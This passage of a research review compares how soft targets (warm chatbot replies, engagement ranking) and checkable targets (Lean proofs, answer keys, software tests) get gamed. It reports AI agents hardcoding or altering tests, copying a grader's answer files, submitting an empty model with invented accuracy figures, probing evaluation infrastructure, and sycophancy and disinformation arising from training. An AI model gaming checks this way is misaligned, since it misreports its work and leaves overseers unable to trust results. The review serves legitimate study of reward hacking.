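- Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Three models that learned from cold, direct versions of the same replies changed little or improved. Their error rates moved between 3 points up and 13 points down.

Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

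This is a side effect of training for warmth. The models learned by imitating examples, so they had no empathy score to game. The researchers suggest that in human writing, warm language often goes together with not contradicting people, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar risk for length penalties. If warmth and agreement are linked this way, rewarding warmth would probably increase both, and raters who enjoy agreement would strengthen the effect.

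### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Agreement is often correct, and a model can be too reluctant to give it. The original Qwen model failed to clear 39% of the Reddit posters who had done nothing wrong. If wrongly clearing someone and wrongly failing to clear them count equally, the lower bar for clearing people does no harm overall, since it raises the share of posts handled correctly from 63.5% to about 64.5% in the example above. To object to the lower bar, one has to argue that wrongly clearing someone is the worse mistake. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give some support to this view, because people the AI sided with were less willing to make amends. Ignoring a direct request for honesty is also hard to defend.

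A reply can also be warm without agreeing with the poster. Human annotators checked 150 replies for Zhang, Xie and colleagues, and 52 were warm and still named something the poster had done wrong. So even a small model can sometimes write a kind reply that includes criticism.

RLVER offers weaker support. Its best model lost only 1.2 points on a mathematics test and improved slightly in coding. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also kept most of their scores on standard tests while making more mistakes elsewhere. Standard tests can miss such mistakes because their questions don't come from users who are sad and hope to hear that they're right.

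Ibrahim and colleagues allow that a model might be made warmer without becoming less accurate. They suggest rewarding both qualities together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something close to the second idea. They had found that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. To test whether the training data was to blame, they rewrote the users' messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the model didn't learn warmth as going along with a pleasant user. This reduced jailbreaks in experiments on four models, which suggests that part of the damage comes from the examples developers choose. But resisting a hostile user is a different skill from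 correcting a sad user who is mistaken, which is where Ibrahim and colleagues' models did worst.

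## Engagement in recommender systems and chatbots

Developers who train a chatbot for warmth usually have a person, or a model standing in for one, judge how a reply felt. Social media companies mostly rank posts by *engagement* instead, which means actions such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching to the end. They can count these actions without asking anyone to judge the posts.

### How an engagement ranker works

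For each post it could show a user, the ranker predicts how likely that user is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, P(\text{action } i)$$

Twitter, now called X, released its formula in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, it was the first major platform to do so. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that a newer version predicts 15 actions, including how long the user will look at the post and whether the user will block or report its author.

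*Engagement Weight Calculator*, a walk-through of Twitter's code, lists weights from March 2023 of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user could see either a friend's garden photos or a politician's insult, and only likes and replies count. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's garden photos | 30% | 1% | 0.285 |
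| Politician's insult | 2% | 6% | 0.82 |

The insult scores much higher than the garden photos, although the user would say they want more garden photos and fewer insults. Even if the user were certain to like the photos, the photos would score only 0.635, because one reply counts for as much as 27 likes. This can happen without anyone at the company favoring anger, because replies carry a large weight and anger produces replies.

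### An exact measure of the wrong thing

A platform records nearly every click and reply correctly. The ranker's predictions can be wrong, but the platform soon sees what the user did and can correct them, so the gap between the score and the behavior it predicts is small. The gap between that behavior and what people want when they think about it is larger. More data on behavior won't close that gap, because it would only help the platform predict behavior, such as angry replies, more accurately.

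Counting replies is as objective, fast and inexpensive as running a software test. But a proxy can be exact and still reflect the target poorly, so exact measurement does not make a target safe from gaming.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how optimizing for engagement can go wrong even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but with chips, the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

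In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. The thoughtful side gets an average value $v$ from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability $q$. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability $p$, which they call the content's moreishness, whether or not the thoughtful side is still interested.

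A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of $v - W$. In the second phase, the thoughtful side wants to leave but the impulsive side keeps scrolling, for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

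If $S$ would be negative, the thoughtful side never opens the app, and both values are zero. The table applies these formulas to an invented user with $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | Items seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.90, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer (q = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (p = 0.80) | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
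| Slightly beyond that (p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them, even though the user gets seven times as much value from one as from the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits.

Moreish content can also be better. Suppose $v$ rises from 1.5 to 1.9 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then climbs to 6 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at about $p = 0.9$, where sessions are longest (about 19 items). Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they optimized against reward models. In their experiments it came from errors in the proxy, while here the platform measures session length perfectly.

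The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does. It also assumes that the thoughtful side's judgment is what the user really wants, which can't be tested with the data. Someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may still have enjoyed it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranker would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

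The table shows how the ranker's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranker also chose tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, ranking for engagement went against readers' stated preferences. Overall, though, readers slightly preferred the tweets the ranker chose, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking fails in general.

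Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and the audit covers only one point in time. People may also answer surveys in ways that make them look good. One strength of the comparison is that both sets of tweets came from the same users' feeds and the same people judged them.

In a later study, researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with each user's answers to a survey about personal values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch came mostly from users' replies, which made up only 6.8% of their interactions but seemed to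 have an outsized influence on the ranking. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with this diagnosis. In a post on X addressed to 404 Media's readers, he said the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that the company had since multiplied its weight by 15 for posts by friends. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the invented example, the same change would raise the garden photos' score from 0.285 to about 2.2, well above the insult's, but it would boost insults posted by friends just as much.

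### What happens when the ranking changes

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking weights to favor comments and shares, hoping to increase "meaningful social interactions" between friends. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents in which the company's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. This resembles X's problem with replies, but Facebook's change reached everyone at once, so there was no comparison group.

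*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* describes a field experiment that hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their time to other platforms. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity. These results are good evidence that toxicity raises engagement, so a ranker that maximizes engagement will tend to rank toxic posts higher.

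But a platform does not always lose engagement when it stops favoring such posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to re-rank feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feed or to one of five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up, and others added news or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

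| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings toward own party and the other, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.04 standard deviations |

The increase on X suggests that its ranker was not even maximizing the time people spent there. The last row complicates the case against engagement ranking, because the alternative feeds made people's reported experiences slightly worse. Two of these feeds, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes, caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for political opponents.

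Other results are also mixed. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down in people's X feeds for ten days, and that the gap in feelings between the parties shrank by 2.1 points. Earlier experiments with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a partial explanation for such null results. They paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow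 new accounts, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, so turning the ranker off didn't undo all of its effects.

The ranked feed raised engagement, but neither switch measurably affected people's well-being or their feelings toward the other party. This fits the claim that engagement is a poor proxy, though it doesn't show that higher engagement makes people worse off.

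All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else kept posting under the existing ranker. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people also learn from ranking which posts spread, which gradually changes what everyone can see. The toxicity experiment supports part of this, because users who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer. If the effect is large, short experiments understate what engagement ranking does.

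### In defense of engagement

Engagement does carry information about what people value. In September 2026, while Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer a feed without recommendations, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the ranked feed. According to *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026), he said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply. Mosseri has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Milli and colleagues' audit also found that users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall.

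People answer differently when pollsters ask in general terms. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Heavy users may benefit most from ranking, or they may have grown used to it. The poll doesn't show which, just as session length doesn't show whether users value the content or find it hard to resist.

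The obvious correction is to ask people about individual posts. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Surveys therefore help, but they bias the feed toward the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and the feed did not become more one-sided.

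Users seldom fill in surveys or press "not interested", but they click constantly, so platforms still rely mainly on engagement. Another approach is to ask users once about their values and have a language model rank posts accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that the order of posts in feeds people set up this way was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. This shows how different the two rankings are, but not whether people would be happier with the new one after a year.

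Ratings of single posts can also miss what people want from a feed as a whole, since someone who welcomes one angry post may not want twenty. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered the balance and diversity of their feeds rather than judging each post in isolation.

### Moloch's Bargain

A ranker can only choose among existing posts, but a language model can write new ones to suit the score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election or posting about the news.

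In the news setting, a model read an article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies and picked the post each of them preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the post the majority chose. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' posts for disinformation and other problems.

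The paper's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure means that the trained Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen's posts, where 50% would be a tie; it does not measure clicks. The disinformation figure means that the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 among the 1,024 test articles. The table gives the results for text feedback in all three settings.

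| Setting and problem | Model | Wins against untrained model | Problem before | Problem after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News posts, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
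| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Five of the six rows show an increase, but most of the increases are small, and Llama's news posts became more accurate. A modest change looks large as a percentage when the starting rate is low. The abstract also reports that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs combine results from different runs. For example, the 4.9% comes from Llama and the 22.3% from Qwen with the other training method.

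These rates are so low that a labeling error rate of even a few percent would be as large as the whole effect. El and Zou checked only 20 of GPT-4o's disinformation labels for news posts by hand and found two errors. Some cases are also mild. In the paper's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

The mechanism is still plausible because the simulated readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not penalize an invented detail that made a post more vivid. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but training rewarded only the audience's choice. Real readers may know more and, as El and Zou acknowledge, might punish fabrication. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen posts would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from training on the model's own writing.

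El and Zou tested the simulation against real people in one setting. People chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The training therefore made the model more persuasive to real people too, at least for sales. The side effects depended more on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education and income, disinformation in news posts rose in only one of the four runs, and the average increase was 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the original audience. Exaggerated sales claims and populist campaign messages increased with both audiences, which makes those results more convincing than the better-known one about disinformation.

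### Chatbots that people return to

A chatbot company can record conversation length and return visits as exactly as a platform records clicks. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) warn that developers could use click rates, users' sentiment and agreement in conversation to make models more persuasive very quickly. They do not measure the effects of such training.

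The evidence about return visits is mostly indirect. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to use a sycophantic AI again. If those intentions match behavior, a developer who rewards return visits will reward sycophancy, even without collecting thumbs-up ratings. Choosing which version of a model to release can have the same effect without any training. OpenAI measured usage, among other things, when it tested the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. A company that releases whichever version people use most is applying best-of-n selection with a very small n to engagement.

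Two differences could make engagement riskier for chatbots than for feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with vast content to a host who can engineer each chip to maximize how many the guest eats. A chatbot is closer to that host than any feed is, because it writes every reply for one person. It can also directly delay the end of a visit, for example by closing each reply with a question or by sounding hurt when the user tries to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these behaviors would raise $p$ and leave $v$ unchanged. But a good question can also help someone think, which would raise both.

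Conversation length is an especially ambiguous score for practical requests. Someone whose router has stopped working wants one correct reply, but a model trained for length would score higher by giving the steps one at a time. For someone who is lonely, a long conversation could be exactly what they wanted or a substitute for calling a friend, and the logged minutes would be the same in both cases. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

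## Checkable targets and the ways they are gamed

A platform can count replies exactly and still learn little about what its users want. Tests and answer keys have the same weakness to a lesser degree. They don't depend on anyone's opinion, but each covers only part of what the developer intended, and a policy can exploit what is left out. How much they cover varies widely.

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
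|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step of the argument | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Stored numerical answer | The final figure | How the policy arrived at it |
| Hidden tests | A program's output on inputs the policy can't see | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Visible tests | A program's output on inputs the policy can read | All other inputs |

### Formal proof and the Riemann hypothesis

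In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program called the kernel checks each step. As long as the kernel works, any error must be in the statement being proved.

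On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and places all of its nontrivial zeros on a single line. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

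1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

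A prover could also cheat by assuming something it ought to prove. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) ruled this out by listing the assumptions behind the main theorems, which were only Lean's three standard axioms.

The first and third grounds matter most for gaming. Other people had fixed the statement in advance, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made it easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and for any $n$ of 3 or more it rules out

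$$a^n + b^n = c^n.$$

A natural way to state in Lean that $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ has no positive integer solutions mistakenly allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be zero, which makes $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. A policy rewarded only for proving the statement would earn nothing, but one rewarded for either proving or disproving it could earn the full reward with this one-line counterexample.

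Most mathematicians who know Lean would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. Xena describes a version of the Hodge conjecture that takes over 10,000 lines to state. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is reasonable evidence against accidental slips, which would often make the theorem false. It would be weaker evidence if the system could revise the definitions until a proof went through.

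Readers can also mistake what a proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a related complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, because an AI that translates an argument into Lean can change it until it compiles. This matters little if the developer only wants to know whether a correctly stated theorem is true, since any valid proof shows that. But compiling is only a proxy for whether a written argument is sound, and a policy could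 game it by quietly replacing a bad argument with a good one.

The kernel can fail too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. The developers pushed a fix for Lean's kernel an hour after the bug was reported to them, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

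Lean has since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. No humor judge has a guarantee close to this. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the compiler used to turn con-leche into a working program might still contain bugs. A second version, con-ron, therefore uses a different programming language, and a false proof would have to get past both. Both accepted the Riemann proof.

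### Answer keys and software tests

An answer key checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. A policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing questions with many possible answers. If the answer is a three-digit number, for example, a blind guess has a 1 in 900 chance of being right.

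A program has to work on far more inputs than anyone can test. Suppose it gives the wrong output on a share $f$ of inputs, and the developer draws $k$ hidden tests at random. The program passes all of them with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-f)^k.$$

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Chance of passing 10 hidden tests | Tests needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
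| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A few hidden tests can catch crude failures, but catching rare ones takes a very large number. Real tests are also usually not a random sample of the inputs that matter, so a program can do better on them than the formula predicts.

The formula no longer applies when the tests are visible. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored outputs passes every time, even if it fails on all other inputs. Programmers call this special-casing or hardcoding. An agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) may also be able to change the tests or the script that runs them, or find a file that contains the grader's answers.

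*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark that leaves several of these options open. Agents received 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with visible tests and the script that runs them. The researchers held back up to ten further tests per problem. Nine problems had faulty tests, for example because they accepted only one of several correct outputs. The table separates these from the 145 clear problems.

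| Agent | Hardcoded or altered tests, clear problems | Partial shortcuts, clear problems | Hardcoded tests, faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% | 22.2% |

All three agents cheated far more often when no honest program could reliably pass the tests, although nine problems is a very small sample. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in training, where policies exploited flawed judges much more on hard problems than on easy ones.

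No hardcoded solution to a clear problem passed all the hidden tests, but three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts did because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

### How often current models cheat

Newer benchmarks give agents longer tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as searching logs and training a small machine-learning model. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. One log search took about eight steps to do honestly, but OpenAI's o3 finished it in two by finding one of the grader's files and copying the answers. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model along with made-up but plausible accuracy figures.

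Rates of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model did only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of a percent or two. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero but with much less reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6% of cases. Reinforcement learning probably explains the gap, but this isn't proven, because the rest of their training after the base model also differed. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

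Models have also cheated in cybersecurity tests. In a typical task, the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, without going outside the permitted area. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search such runs for forbidden actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. When a setup error made one task impossible, the model persisted and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

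In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

The widest range of cheating rates comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Estimates this imprecise can't reliably rank models with similar scores, but no plausible error would close the gap between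 the highest and lowest rates.

Gaming a checkable target is not rare in general, but it is not inevitable either, and the developer's choice of model can matter more than almost any other factor.

### Why these rates can't be pooled

The benchmarks measure different things, so an average of these figures can't be meaningfully compared with a rate for soft targets.

| Source | What counts | Share of what | Result |
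|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Hardcoded or altered tests | Clear problems | 0.7% to 2.1%, three agents |
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit | Tasks attempted | 0% to 13.9%, 13 models |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed | 37.1%, 22 models together |
| Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, 20 models |

The choice of denominator alone can more than double a reported cheating rate. In Kouremetis's experiment, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved 26.1% honestly. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all attempts and 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits also covered other models, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the increase is real.

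Definitions of gaming also differ. Gray Swan includes a case where an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but *EvilGenie* has no category for it.

The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of hardcoding just as much. Codex hardcoded tests on one of 145 clear problems and four of nine faulty ones, or 3.2% overall. If half of the problems had been faulty, the same rates for each type would have produced an overall rate of about 23%.

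Every measured rate of cheating depends on how researchers looked for it. The US standards agency NIST cautions that its figures show what its current review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by planting exploits in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. However, the rate then depends on which exploits the researcher planted.

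All these figures also describe finished models, whose developers may have trained them not to cheat. The figures don't measure how quickly an untrained policy would learn to cheat.

### Models that were slow to learn

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to watch that learning happen. The group wrote roughly 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker provided the gold score. Some exploits were trivial, such as putting a certain string in a comment. The problem descriptions contained hints disguised as specifications or error messages.

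The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless their instructions told them to look for exploits, although the researchers had expected cheating to spread quickly. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap wasn't deliberate cheating, since some honest but buggy programs passed because the flawed checker tested too little.

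The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, could each find about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

This is consistent with the idea of exposure. It is also some evidence that checkable targets are harder to game, because few policies start by looking for a flaw in the grader. But the evidence comes from mid-sized models in one family, and Deng and colleagues did see coding policies come to cheat widely. Stronger models that explore their surroundings during ordinary work, as o3 did in the log search, will come across more exploits without being told to look.

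### Patches and disputes

A gamed test tends to leave clear evidence. The code can be checked for the stored outputs, and a log records whether the agent opened the grader's file. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged as cheating and agreed with the classifier on 47. The three errors were all borderline cases.

People can usually fix a flaw once they can identify it. Thaman made the environments harder to exploit, for example by removing the folder that held the grader's files. This cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Reward models have been harder to fix, as attempts to correct their length bias showed.

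Gaming a target that depends on taste is usually a matter of degree. No single sentence marks where a warm reply becomes flattering, and careful readers may disagree about when it does. A developer who suspects gaming has to collect many ratings to show that the average answer has drifted, then persuade colleagues that the drift is bad.

This contrast is typical, but it has exceptions in both directions. The target in *EvilGenie* can be checked with software tests, yet its partial shortcuts are a matter of degree and open to dispute. Some are programs that solve small inputs properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned but not as reward hacking, and they allow that such a program might be an honest best effort. Counting them as hacking, which is a matter of judgment, would raise Claude Code's hacking rate on clear problems from 2.1% to 22.8%.

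Rules about which actions are permitted can also be disputed. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, and AISI accepts that a few may have misunderstood the task.

Patching a flaw doesn't always stop exploitation, either. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, blocking one flaw only delayed exploitation until the policy turned to another. Kouremetis found something similar with instructions. The strictest version, a list of forbidden behaviors with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the study's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure.

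Some failures on soft targets are as easy to spot as a hardcoded test. Anyone can see when a model that writes jokes ends every sentence with a laughing emoji, or when a painted tennis player has three arms, and developers could target both faults directly.

In all these cases, a developer can describe the bad answer without appealing to taste. This is possible more often with checkable targets, because they come with a specification to compare the answer against. When the specification is vague, a dispute about code can look much like a dispute about poetry. When a soft target goes wrong in a way that everybody recognizes, the developer needs to patch it more than to have a panel of critics judge it.

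### Comparing the two kinds of target directly

To learn whether the target itself makes the difference, a researcher would train the same model with the same method for the same number of steps, changing only the target. The benchmarks above vary other things, since Thaman compares models with different training and Kouremetis compares instructions. Hong and colleagues come closer. They trained the same image generator for beauty and for consistency with the prompt, but used learned models to score both.

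Gray Swan's tracker scores the same models on several kinds of failure. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a rate of 18.6% for cheating on tasks and 17.0% for sycophancy. These similar rates don't show that the two targets are about equally easy to game, because they come from different scenarios with different scoring, and the tracker tests finished models without training them on either target.

A fair comparison of jokes and sums would need at least three training runs, because the two differ both as targets and in how developers usually score them.

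| Run | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematics | Rule that compares final answers |
| B | Mathematics | LLM judge |
| C | Jokes | LLM judge |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of replacing a rule with a judge, and comparing B with C would come closer to showing the effect of the target. In Lyu and colleagues' study, which resembles run B, some policies learned to write planted kinds of wrong answer that a rule comparing final answers would have rejected. This suggests that a good part of the advantage usually credited to mathematics comes from the rule. A developer who grades mathematics with an LLM judge may lose much of that advantage.

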